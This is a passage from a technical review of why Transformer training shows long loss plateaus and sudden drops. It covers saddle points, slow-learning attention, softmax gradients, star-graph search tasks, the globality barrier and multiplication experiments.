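| None | Yes | about 0.95 |
| Query and key matrices, with the embeddings | No | about 0.45 |
| All attention matrices, with the embeddings | No | about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward network | Yes | high |
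| Embeddings and final output layer | Yes | high |

The finished attention matrices produce the right pattern only with the finished embeddings. Because the finished embeddings alone didn't remove the plateau, the attention matrices must be responsible for removing it. This is good evidence that attention is the bottleneck in this task.

These results don't explain why attention is slow to learn, a question that Gopalani and Hu leave open. Saddle-point theory predicts the same results, since starting with trained query and key matrices would put the network far from the saddle, while starting with a trained feed-forward network would not.

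### Other tasks and early language models

The permutation task comes closer to an averaging solution. A two-layer network reads 16 numbers, followed by a random reordering that differs for every sequence, and must write the numbers in the new order. At the intermediate stage mentioned earlier, it wrote the right numbers in the wrong order and did not yet use the reordering. Repetition had already declined by step 100, before this partial solution appeared.

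Repetition in the training data doesn't seem to cause the repeated outputs. In another task, each output is the running total of the inputs modulo 17, and two neighbouring outputs are never equal. The network still produced only a few different tokens early in training, and its hidden states reached a similarity of 0.8. When the correct answer was the first number written 16 times, the loss had no visible plateau.

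Gopalani and Hu found similar signs in language models. They gave 100 science questions to early saved copies of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, and had each one generate eight tokens per question. The similarity between the last layer's hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

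This is weak evidence that large models are slow to learn the right attention pattern. A model that has learned only how common each word is will make the same prediction everywhere, whatever its attention is doing. The loss of language models also falls fast in this early phase, as Adler and colleagues found, so there is no plateau to explain.

### The softmax as a cause

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) suggested, two years before Gopalani and Hu's experiments, that attention may be slow to learn because the softmax can make the gradients of the query and key weights very small. A later version of the paper (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis.

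Their main task uses pictures with four quadrants. Two diagonally opposite quadrants contain handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two contain items of clothing. If the digits match, the network must name the item at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left. It gets feedback only on its final answer, so it has to learn from that alone that the digits matter. The digits correspond to the pointer, and the two items of clothing to the blocks.

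The network was a seven-layer vision Transformer, which treats small patches of the picture as tokens. It learned to recognise the clothing, then plateaued at about the accuracy of naming one of the two items at random. In seven of ten runs, it later learned to use the digits, after an average of 207 epochs (passes through the training data). In the other three, it did not learn this within 300 epochs. A convolutional network with a similar number of weights learned the whole task in about three epochs.

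Hoffmann and colleagues then changed the data so that the top-right item was correct 65 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the plateau rose, and they concluded that the network always chose the more likely location. But accuracy depends only on the network's top answer. A network that gave the two items probabilities of 65 and 35 per cent would be as accurate as one that was certain of the first, and would have a lower loss. So the network may still be producing a weighted blend of the two answers on the plateau.

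In a run that never left the plateau, the network had information about the digits. A simple linear classifier could identify them from the network's internal vectors, but it could not determine which item of clothing the network should name. The attention maps showed that the network attended to the clothing and largely ignored the digits.

The softmax could make this persist. The network first divides each score by a temperature $\tau$, which was 8 in this model. The effect of a score on its own attention weight $\alpha_j$ is then $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)/\tau$, which contains the same factor that flattens the loss when attention is concentrated. At a weight of 0.01, this effect is 0.0012. At a weight of 0.5, it is 0.031, or 25 times as large. A token that gets little attention therefore produces little gradient for increasing that attention. The gradient of the value matrix does not contain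 the factor $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. In the first layer, Hoffmann and colleagues measured query and key gradients about 3 to 10 times smaller than those of the value matrix.

### Making attention less uniform

If this account is right, making attention more uneven should help. The most effective method was NormSoftmax, an existing technique that divides the scores by their own standard deviation $\sigma$ when it is smaller than the usual temperature:

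$$\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\min(\sigma(QK^\top),\,\tau)}\right),$$

where $QK^\top$ is the table of raw scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. With a temperature of 8, a token one standard deviation above the average gets only 1.01 times the weight of an average token. With NormSoftmax, it gets 2.7 times as much. (In the image experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues used the variance instead of the standard deviation because it worked better.)

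They also tried a harder version of the task, in which the digit and the clothing in each row randomly swap places.

| Method | Runs that learned the main task | Average epoch in those runs | Runs that learned the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, temperature 8 | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature 40 | 3 of 10 | 175 | not tested |
| Temperature 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
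| Query, key and value gradients rescaled to equal size | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

Rescaling failed on the harder task, which suggests that the overall size of the gradients isn't the main problem. These networks were also trained with a variant of Adam, which already compensates for small gradients. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the digit regions contribute much less to the key gradients than the clothing regions. Rescaling a whole matrix doesn't change this imbalance. A more plausible version of their account is that larger gradients from the clothing obscure the weak signal from the digits.

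NormSoftmax and lower temperatures change the gradients, but they also make attention more uneven from the start, so the network begins further from averaging its input. Their success supports the idea that attention is the bottleneck, but it doesn't prove that small gradients are the reason.

The difficulty of comparing the digits also affects whether training succeeds. In one variant, the network had to sort the digits 1 to 4 into two groups before comparing them, and no method, including NormSoftmax, succeeded in any of four runs. When the network only had to compare the digits' colours, the ordinary softmax succeeded every time. The ordinary softmax also succeeded in all four runs of the main task, under every learning-rate schedule, when training lasted 3,000 epochs, so the plateau was long but not permanent.

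NormSoftmax helped in some more realistic settings. With NormSoftmax, a 12-layer language model trained on Wikipedia left its early plateau sooner, and a version of GPT-2 that learned to label handwritten characters from examples in its input reached higher average accuracy over four runs.

### Plateaus without a softmax

The softmax isn't necessary for a plateau, because Gopalani and Hu found plateaus with linear attention, which has no softmax. They chose linear attention to rule out the small gradients that Hoffmann and colleagues had described as the cause. When they repeated the experiment with softmax attention, the plateau was longer, so the softmax may still add to the delay.

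Linear attention can also learn slowly, because its output depends on the product of the query, key, value and output matrices, and small values in any of them weaken the gradients of the others. The experiment therefore removes one possible cause of slow learning but leaves this one in place.

Zucchet and colleagues studied the opposite case, a toy model that has a softmax but no query or key matrices. The target is a linear function of the last of $T$ tokens, each a random vector of $d$ numbers. The model has one adjustable attention score per position and a matrix that it applies to the weighted average of the tokens. Two numbers describe its progress: $w$, which measures how far the matrix has moved towards the right one, and $\Delta a$, the lead of the last token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they approximately follow

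$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt d}.$$

As with $v$ in the pointer example, only $w$ changes at first, and it changes slowly. As $w$ grows, $\Delta a$ starts to grow, which makes $w$ grow faster. The gradient with respect to $w$ is small but nonzero at the starting point, so that point is not a saddle. A gentle slope can therefore produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop, even without a product of query and key weights.

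In simulations of this model, the length of the plateau was proportional to $T^{0.99}d^{0.49}$, so doubling the sequence length almost doubled the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues also trained a two-layer Transformer with Adam on a more realistic version of the task. Its plateau grew as $T^{0.80}d^{1.29}$, so doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 1.7 times as long. The exponents depended on the optimiser, the architecture and the details of the task, but longer sequences still led to longer plateaus.

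### Why attention lags behind the output layer

In this toy model, attention can't start learning until the output matrix has learned something. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (October 2026) proves that this order can determine whether a network learns a task at all.

The network reads a string of any length, made up of $d$ different symbols, and must decide whether it contains a particular target symbol. It has one attention head, with a score $e_i$ and an output weight $\beta_i$ for each symbol. If $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$, the network's output is

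$$f = \sum_i \gamma_i\beta_i - 1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \gamma_i\Big(\beta_i - \sum_j\gamma_j\beta_j\Big).$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero and attention gets no gradient. If they are random, there is a gradient, but it does not necessarily favour the target symbol. The gradient reliably directs attention to the target only after the output layer has given the target a distinctive weight.

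The theorem covers training in separate phases. Taking one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then training the output layer further can reduce the loss as far as desired for every target symbol. Training attention before the output layer, from a uniform start, leaves the loss above a fixed level for some target symbols. Training only one of the two layers also fails for some targets.

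The proof uses a much larger step size for attention than for the output layer. For 50 symbols and a loss of 0.01, its conditions allow at most 24.5 for the output layer but require more than 20,000 for attention. These conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but they give an idea of how weak the attention gradient is.

Experiments on six tasks mostly agreed with the theory. With 50 symbols, training only the output layer reached 86 per cent accuracy, because the proportion of target symbols in a string is a useful clue. Training attention for one step and then the output layer again raised this to 100 per cent. The same three phases solved the single-location regression task of Marion and colleagues, which closely resembles the pointer example. The test loss was 0.01, compared with 0.43 when the attention step came first.

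The exception was a task in which the network had to check for two target symbols at once. Training attention alone reached 94 per cent accuracy, the three-phase method reached 93 per cent, and ordinary training of all weights together reached 99 per cent. This model had four heads with random output weights, and some heads may have favoured a target symbol from the start. The lag may therefore matter less in networks with many heads, such as most large Transformers.

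The proof explains the order of learning better than it explains long plateaus. In ordinary training on the 50-symbol task, the target's lead in attention grew quickly, reaching 0.1 by step 31 and 0.9 by step 127. The order can also be less clear at later stages. Yüksel and colleagues compared their network with others that received only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. Its predictions came close to those of each restricted network in turn, which suggests that it learned each new attention pattern together with how to use it.

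### Longer inputs and longer plateaus

If finding the right tokens is the bottleneck, adding irrelevant tokens should lengthen the plateau even when the rest of the task stays the same. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells where a lookup table determines each new cell from the three nearest cells in the row above.

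Each sequence contained 16 rows in four colours and followed one of 256 random tables. A four-layer Transformer had to work out which table applied and predict the next cells. The right attention pattern always included the same three cells in the previous row, but the wider the rows were, the more cells separated those three from the cell the network was predicting.

As the rows grew from 4 to 256 cells, the plateau became many times longer. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues then added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct cells. The plateau shrank to about 100 steps and no longer depended on the width of the rows.

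Sixteen rows of 512 cells make 8,192 tokens, so a head that attends uniformly to all of them puts only 0.04 per cent of its weight on the three correct cells. Adding a bonus of 8 to each of those cells' scores would raise this to about 52 per cent.

In most settings, the number of lookup tables, colours or table applications between rows had little effect on the length of the plateau. The length thus depended less on what the network had to compute than on which positions it had to attend to. However, Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per batch fixed, so wider rows also meant fewer sequences in each update.

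In a second task, each output bit depended on whether a fixed selection of input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. When there were 16 input bits and each output bit depended on three of them, the loss of a one-layer network fell in jumps, and the network learned one output bit at each jump. In the jump that the researchers examined closely, two heads shifted from roughly uniform attention to attention on the correct three bits.

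There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, but about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32. With 32 input bits, the network learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all 32. The right pattern is easy to find when the output depends on all 32 because attention is already uniform.

This task doesn't isolate the search for an attention pattern as well as the cellular automata do, because a network that finds only two of the three relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. Even so, adding a bonus to the correct attention scores let the network learn the task almost at once.

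The architecture also made a large difference. More attention heads led to a lower final loss on both tasks, possibly because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. MLP-Mixer, which learns directly how to mix positions instead of comparing queries with keys, learned the bit-selection task about ten times faster than the Transformer. It did worse on the cellular automata, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately for every position.

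### Random timing in language models

Baherwani and colleagues also looked for sudden changes in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten training runs with different random starts for each size. In one test, the models had to complete the second copy of a string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

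To test whether attention was responsible, the researchers took the first saved copy of a model that gave the right answer and the copy just before it. They transferred attention patterns from the later copy to the earlier one, leaving its other weights unchanged. With the patterns of up to 16 heads, the earlier copy recovered most of the improvement. In the string task, two of these heads had changed from attending roughly uniformly to attending to the previous token and the token to copy.

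Attention was not always uniform before it changed. In a test of which person a sentence refers to, one head first attended strongly to the wrong name and later switched to the right one, so the slow step there was correcting a pattern that was already selective.

The transfer experiment shows that the rest of the earlier model could already use the new patterns. It is less informative about the long period before that earlier copy was saved, because the two copies were at most 1,000 steps apart and the rest of the model was almost equally well trained in both. The researchers also selected the heads that most raised the probability of the right answer, and in a copying task, a pattern that points to the right token is nearly enough to produce the answer.

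The models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tests covered only simple abilities. The timing also varied between examples of the same task. Language models' overall training loss falls fairly smoothly while such abilities appear, so the plateaus here are in the probability of particular answers.

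## The case that the right solution gets too little training signal

A third explanation is that the gradient of the loss may do little to guide the network toward the right solution until the network has almost found it. This can happen because an easier rule has already removed the errors that would have pushed the network toward the right solution. It can also happen without an easier rule, if solving part of the task doesn't lower the loss.

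### How an easy rule can use up the gradient

The idea that one feature can crowd out another is older than the research on plateaus in Transformers. By about 2020, researchers were using the term *simplicity bias* for the tendency of gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, and *gradient starvation* for one way this can come about. Take a classifier with labels $y = \pm 1$, features $x_i$ and output $f = \sum_i w_i x_i$. With the cross-entropy loss $\ln(1+e^{-yf})$, one training example pushes the weight $w_i$ by an amount proportional to

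$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{y\,x_i}{1+e^{yf}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every feature. It is 2 when $f = 0$ and about 149 once an easy feature has raised $yf$ to 5. A harder feature then gets a gradient about 75 times smaller, even if the network has learned nothing about it yet.

A more recent account looks at how fast a network learns different features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a table that shows how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another. In extremely wide networks, this table stays nearly constant during training. Its eigenvectors are then patterns of output across the training set that the network learns independently of one another. With squared error, the remaining error along pattern $i$ after time $t$ is

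$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalue. The network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first.

Lim and colleagues mainly analysed linear networks on data that form clusters. Suppose cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data, the cluster means $\mu_k$ are perpendicular to each other, and the average variance within clusters is $\sigma^2$. The eigenvalue for the direction of cluster $k$ is then $\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2 + \sigma^2$. For example, if 95 per cent of the examples contain a shortcut and 5 per cent don't, both means have length 1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15. The network therefore learns the common direction seven times as fast. It also gives that direction more weight at the end of training, 0.90 against 0.33. If the clusters had no internal variance,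 both final weights would be 1 and only the speed would differ.

The theory covers linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in small convolutional ones. In a set of bird pictures where 95 per cent of waterbirds appeared in front of water, the directions with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background. Lim and colleagues also showed that a shortcut can dominate a linear network even when training penalises very confident outputs. Such a penalty counteracts gradient starvation, so starvation can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

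Both accounts explain a network with a good shortcut better than they explain one on a plateau, because a network on a plateau still makes large errors. (The unigram experiment by Edelman and colleagues is not a clear exception, because their change to the data also made order more useful.) But when the output is a whole sequence, an easy rule can predict most of the tokens perfectly and do no better than chance on the decisive one.

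### Copying along the arms of a star

The best-known example is the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. The input lists, in random order, the edges of a star-shaped graph with $D$ arms, each a chain of $M$ nodes including the shared start node. It also gives the start node and the last node of one arm. The network must write out that arm from start to end. The node labels are random and all the arms look alike, so the network has to connect the given end node to the right first step.

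Suppose the two arms are 7–3–9–4 and 7–1–5–8, and the input gives 4 as the target. The right output is 7, 3, 9, 4. Language models normally train with teacher forcing, predicting each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from their own output. To predict the 9, the network is already given the 3, so it can find the edge 3–9 in its input and copy the other end. Only the 3 requires a search, from 4 back to 9 and from 9 back to 3.

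Bachmann and Nagarajan named this copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. A network that has learned the rule has almost no loss except on the node after the start, where it spreads its probability evenly over the $D$ candidates, giving a loss of $\ln D$. With five arms of five nodes, the average loss over the output is only $\ln 5/5 = 0.32$ nats per token. When the network generates an answer on its own, it picks an arm at random, follows it to the end, and is right $1/D$ of the time.

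Once the network can copy, the other tokens no longer help it learn the decisive node. If it couldn't copy, it would have to find the 9 by going back one edge from the 4, an easier version of the search for the 3. The error on the decisive node stays large, so this is not gradient starvation in the strict sense. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes a failure in two stages. The network first learns to copy, then has to learn the decisive node without any gradient from the later ones. It ends up memorising that node for the training graphs and guessing on new ones.

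### Supervision that makes the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested whether different supervision would solve the problem. The networks were mostly eight-layer Transformers, trained on 100 million freshly generated graphs so that they couldn't memorise the answers. Ordinary training failed even on graphs with only nine nodes. Several changes let the networks learn at least small graphs:

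- hiding some of the earlier answer tokens or replacing them with random ones, which makes copying unreliable;
- scoring predictions of all the later nodes at each step, which worked best when the loss required nearer nodes to rank above more distant ones;
- naming a random node of the arm in the input instead of its last node;
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars.

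Naming a random node and mixing arm lengths both help the network learn, yet both leave the copying rule intact, so copying alone can't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes break the search into smaller tasks. If the named node happens to be two steps from the start, the network can find the first step with one lookup, and once it has learned one lookup it can build on that.

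This account is complicated by networks that learned some graphs from ordinary supervision, even though they could still copy and only one token was decisive. Their input listed each arm's edges in order from the start outwards, interleaved with edges from other arms. The order matters because, under a causal mask, randomly ordered edges require one rule for an edge that comes before the next edge in its arm and another for an edge that comes after it. The amount of signal a network needs evidently depends on how hard the search is.

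The search also seems harder than the choice between arms. In one variant, the network first had to write out the first and last nodes of every arm as pairs. It learned which nodes were first and which were last, and it learned to sort them. But even when given a first node, it usually failed to find the matching last node, although this requires no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task.

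None of these methods worked well on large graphs, and Frydenlund leaves open why a single decisive token is so hard to learn from.

### When averaging misdirects the gradient

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy under ordinary training stayed at 50 per cent however many examples they used. Training the network to predict one additional token at each step raised accuracy to 100 per cent with half a million examples, although the network still generated one token at a time when tested.

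They replaced the star with a binary tree to check whether the extra prediction only prevents copying. In a tree, the path branches at every intermediate node, so copying is no longer enough. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger networks, but predicting extra tokens still did better in most settings. The later decisions in a tree are shorter versions of the first, so ordinary training on trees also includes the smaller tasks that Frydenlund considers necessary.

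Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a simplified two-layer Transformer initially moves the first layer in the wrong direction. The input ends with the target node followed by the start node. In the correct solution, the first layer copies the target from the position before the last token, and the second layer finds that target in the list of edges. But the second layer's attention starts out uniform, so it averages the first layer's outputs over all positions. The right answer appears somewhere in the edge list but never directly before the last token, so gradient descent moves the first layer's attention away from the preceding token and towards tokens further back.

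The additional prediction avoids this problem. In the simplified model, it uses the first layer's output directly. Its correct answer is the target node, which is always just before the last token. The first layer learns to attend to that position, and the second layer can then learn the rest.

This is one of the few proofs in which uniform attention in one layer hinders learning in another. It covers only the start of training, from attention weights of exactly zero, in a model with most of its other weights fixed. Training a model to predict more things isn't always enough, either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method in which a network learns to predict its own next internal vector. Models trained this way solved all the path-star graphs in the tests, while models trained with three methods based on extra tokens did not.

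### The same failure without copying

Copying doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because networks can fail even when the loss covers only the decisive node. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this on star graphs with up to ten arms. A small Transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights learned most of the graphs whose arms had three nodes after the start, but none with four or more. Adding layers or attention heads didn't help. Frydenlund's networks, which could copy, also failed at four nodes after the start.

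The network again learned an easy rule first, which was to name some neighbour of the start node. This brought it to the level of random guessing, and then it memorised the training graphs. In the failed runs with arms of four nodes, the right arm received on average 49, 34, 25 and 20 per cent of the attention on edges in graphs with two, three, four and five arms. Uniform attention would give it almost exactly these shares. The averages would also fit a network that attends strongly to one randomly chosen arm, but the attention maps of failed runs showed no clear pattern.

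Large language models got somewhat further. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to answer without writing out any steps on arms of up to five nodes. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt. Models fine-tuned directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes stayed at chance, but models trained on shorter arms did better than chance on some of these lengths. The models had the capacity for the longer search, but they did not learn the method when trained on it directly.

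When the training text spelled out the search one edge at a time, models learned to trace arms of 20 nodes within 20 weight updates. This is strong evidence that the limit comes from the supervision. Scoring only the first node gives no credit for partial progress, because a network that correctly goes back two edges out of four can still only guess the first node.

### Tasks where no small part of the input helps

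Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, turned this all-or-nothing property into a general measure. The *globality degree* of a task is the smallest number of input positions that a network has to combine before it can predict the answer any better than guessing. The network gets the overall token counts for free, because a Transformer can easily average its input. For an input $X$ of $n$ tokens with answer $Y$, it is the smallest size of a set of positions $S$ with

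$$I\big(X[S],\,\hat P_X;\;Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $\hat P_X$ contains the token counts, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the first two quantities reduces the uncertainty about the answer.

The counts of 0s and 1s are enough to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the question is about a particular half of the bits, the counts don't help, and the network needs every bit in that half because any missing bit could reverse the answer. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary Transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows, a limit they call the globality barrier.

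They proved a case of it with a task that resembles a game with three cups. Each of $n$ blocks in the input describes one reshuffling of the cups, and the network has to predict whether all the cups end up where they started. The total reshuffling is always one of three equally likely possibilities, and only one of them restores the starting order, so the answer is yes a third of the time. If any one block is missing, all three possibilities are still equally likely, so a network that has combined $n-1$ blocks correctly does no better than one that has used none of them. Counting symbols doesn't help, because every input contains the same symbols in a different arrangement.

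The proof starts from the fact that applying reshufflings in a different order usually gives a different result. If we swap the two blocks in five separate neighbouring pairs, the correlation between the old and new answers is only $4^{-5}$, or about 0.001. Before training, the Transformer in the proof isn't biased towards any order of the blocks, because its position vectors are random and it has no causal mask, so each reordered version of the task would be equally hard for it. But one gradient can't point towards exponentially many answers that are nearly uncorrelated with each other.

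More precisely, Abbe and colleagues compared the gradient on the real answers with the gradient on random answers that are yes a third of the time. For any one weight, the squared difference, averaged over the reorderings, is at most

$$\frac{4B^2}{3}\,2^{-n/6},$$

where $B$ is the largest value that training allows for a single gradient. With 120 blocks, this is about a millionth of $B^2$. The gradient itself can still be large. It just contains almost no information about the task, and a little noise or rounding is enough to hide the rest.

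Writing out intermediate results removes the barrier. If the network also has to predict the arrangement of the cups after every block, each prediction depends only on the previous arrangement and one more block. Abbe and colleagues tested the same idea on bits, where the intermediate results were whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. A Transformer with about 10 million weights then learned the answer for the first 200 of 400 bits. They also proved that, for a version of the cup task, a network with space for intermediate results still fails if the loss covers only the final answer. Easier examples also help. In their graph connectivity experiments, adding smaller graphs to the training data let a network learn a problem size it had previously failed on.

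The barrier doesn't explain the averaging solution in the pointer example. Each block in that example contains a little information about the answer on its own, so the globality degree is low, and the conjecture would predict that a Transformer can learn the task efficiently. The theorem also concerns how difficulty grows with input length, so it can't predict how many steps a plateau will last at a fixed length.

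### The missing middle digits

Multiplication lies between these extremes, since some digits of a product are easy to predict and others depend on almost the entire input. For two numbers with digits $a_i$ and $b_j$, counted from the right starting at zero, each digit $c_k$ of the product follows from a running sum:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \Big\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \Big\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10.$$

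The second term is the carry, and it is zero for the first digit. For $23\times 47$, the running sums are 21, 28, 10 and 1, which give the digits 1, 8, 0 and 1 from right to left, so the product is 1081.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, researchers trained a two-layer, four-head Transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the lowest digit first. Under ordinary training, it quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four digits in between. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole products. A 12-layer network did no better.

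The third-lowest digit of the answer depends on six products of input digits and the fourth-lowest on ten, including products that affect them only through carries. To see which of these dependencies the network had learned, the researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured how its predictions changed. The middle digits of its answer did not respond properly to the lower digits of the two factors. The running sums were also hard to read from its internal vectors.

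The researchers compared the network that failed with one of the same size that learned the task. The successful network's training text at first included every intermediate step of the calculation, and the researchers gradually removed these steps until only the question and answer remained. By the end of training, it was 100 per cent accurate. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at various positions, and its second layer collected the results needed for each digit of the answer.

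To test whether intermediate supervision was what the failing network lacked, they added a second loss to ordinary training. A simple linear readout $z_k^h$ from each of two attention heads in the second layer had to predict the running sum at every output digit:

$$L = L_{\text{tokens}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h - \hat c_k\big)^2.$$

With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy without ever seeing a written-out calculation.

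This shows that two layers are enough and that ordinary training fails to find the solution. It is weaker evidence that the original signal was too small, because the added loss also specifies which quantity to compute and which heads should hold it. The middle digits still received gradients, though these may have been uninformative, as in the cup task. Confirming this would require comparing them with the gradients on random digits, which the study doesn't do.

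### Is one line of digits the problem?

The multiplication study attributes the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that each middle digit depends on inputs far away in the sequence. Wei (2026), however, argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in one line, not from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

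Wei arranged two binary numbers as a grid in which the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contained the product $a_i b_j$. A convolutional network with 321 weights then repeatedly updated each cell using only that cell and its eight neighbours. The updates moved the entries diagonally into one column, added them there and passed on the carries. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied all the test numbers correctly, including ones with 4,096 bits.

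The result shows that the distance between dependent inputs changes with the layout and with the number of steps a network can take. It also gives a reason to question the term "long-range", since the two four-digit factors contain only eight digits and attention can reach any of them in one step. The difficulty more likely comes from how many digits the network has to combine than from how far apart they are.

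However, the reply has three weaknesses as an explanation of why the Transformer failed. First, the grid already contains every product of two digits, so the network never has to find the right pairs, which is a large part of what the failing Transformer would have had to learn. (Binary digits also make each product 0 or 1.) Second, training supplied the correct next state of the grid for every update. This is far denser supervision than a loss on the final digits, so the experiment changes both the training signal and the layout. Third, the Transformer with the running-sum loss learned four-digit multiplication with its digits still in one line.

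Wei also trained Transformers on the grid. They predicted single updates perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply their own updates repeatedly, so the layout was not enough without a suitable architecture. The two studies partly answer different questions, because Wei mainly asks whether a method works on longer numbers than those in training. The running-sum loss fixed learning at one length, and that experiment doesn't suggest that the network could multiply longer numbers.

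### Scoring only the answer first

More supervision isn't always better. Small experiments from 2026 compared training on every token of a sequence with training on the answer alone. The task was to combine up to six symmetries of a triangle, which combine in the same way as reorderings of three cups. An easier task with plus and minus signs had proved useless because a network could solve it by counting the minus signs.

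The training data contained sequences of symmetries of all lengths up to six, with more weight on the longer ones. A network can combine the symmetries one after another, or memorise a table with $6^6 = 46{,}656$ entries for the longest sequences. With the usual loss on all tokens, standard Transformers always memorised. An eight-layer Transformer sometimes learned a mostly step-by-step method when the loss covered only the answer until accuracy reached 100 per cent, and all tokens after that.

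Accuracy can't distinguish the two methods, so the evidence comes from inside the networks. In the step-by-step network, most of the intermediate results became readable in order, each in a later layer than the one before. Erasing the internal vectors at the layers where the next step needed them destroyed the network's accuracy. In a network trained on all tokens from the start, no intermediate results were readable before the final answer, and the same erasure reduced accuracy only a little.

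One possible reason is that the other tokens are symmetries chosen at random, so no method can predict them better than chance. Scoring them teaches the network nothing about combining symmetries, and it makes the network use those positions to predict the next symbol, which may leave less room for storing intermediate results. The mixture of lengths probably helped too. In the star graphs of Xu and colleagues, where all the arms had the same length, scoring the answer alone was enough only for the shortest arms.

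These results are only indirect evidence about averaging, because they varied between random seeds and because a network that has memorised the whole table isn't on a plateau. Once a network had learned the step-by-step method, it kept using that method after the switch to the full loss. The full loss is therefore compatible with the method, but it makes the method harder to learn from random starting weights.

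## Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations for the long delay are a flat loss surface, an attention pattern that is slow to learn, and a training signal that is too weak. They overlap a good deal, since all three fit a network whose attention gets a weak gradient near a saddle point, and all three allow for a loss curve that goes flat and then drops. Their predictions differ on whether the plateau is a local minimum, whether gradient noise helps a network leave it, whether the early solution helps or hinders the later one, and what determines the plateau's length.

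Sahasrabudhe's selector task is relevant to all four explanations. Its training set has $D = n_b \times K$ examples, where $n_b$ is the number of strings and $K$ is the number of possible answers for each string. The waiting time is the number of training steps before the loss first falls below half of its plateau value of $\log K$.

### Local minimum or saddle point

A network needs noise to leave a local minimum but not to leave a saddle point. The slow-attention explanation requires neither a local minimum nor a saddle point, because a gentle slope was enough to produce a plateau in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues. The weak-signal explanation is compatible with any of the three.

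In the selector task, the plateau was not a local minimum, because the lowest curvature was negative at every value of $K$ that Sahasrabudhe checked. For $K=20$, the lowest curvature was about $-0.005$ and the highest was 2.8. Successive weight changes on the plateau pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04, but the similarity rose to about 0.8 when the loss dropped. The weights seem to have moved in no consistent direction until they reached a path that steadily lowered the loss.

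Negative curvature doesn't prove that the network was at a saddle point, since a gentle slope can have it too. The measured curvature also can't account for the timing. Under plain gradient descent with the step size of 0.001 used here, a small displacement along the downward direction would grow by a factor of $e$ only once every

$$\frac{1}{0.001 \times 0.005} = 200{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

The network left the plateau after a few thousand training steps. Sahasrabudhe used AdamW, a variant of Adam that rescales the update to each weight, so the raw curvature of the loss is a poor guide to how fast the network could escape.

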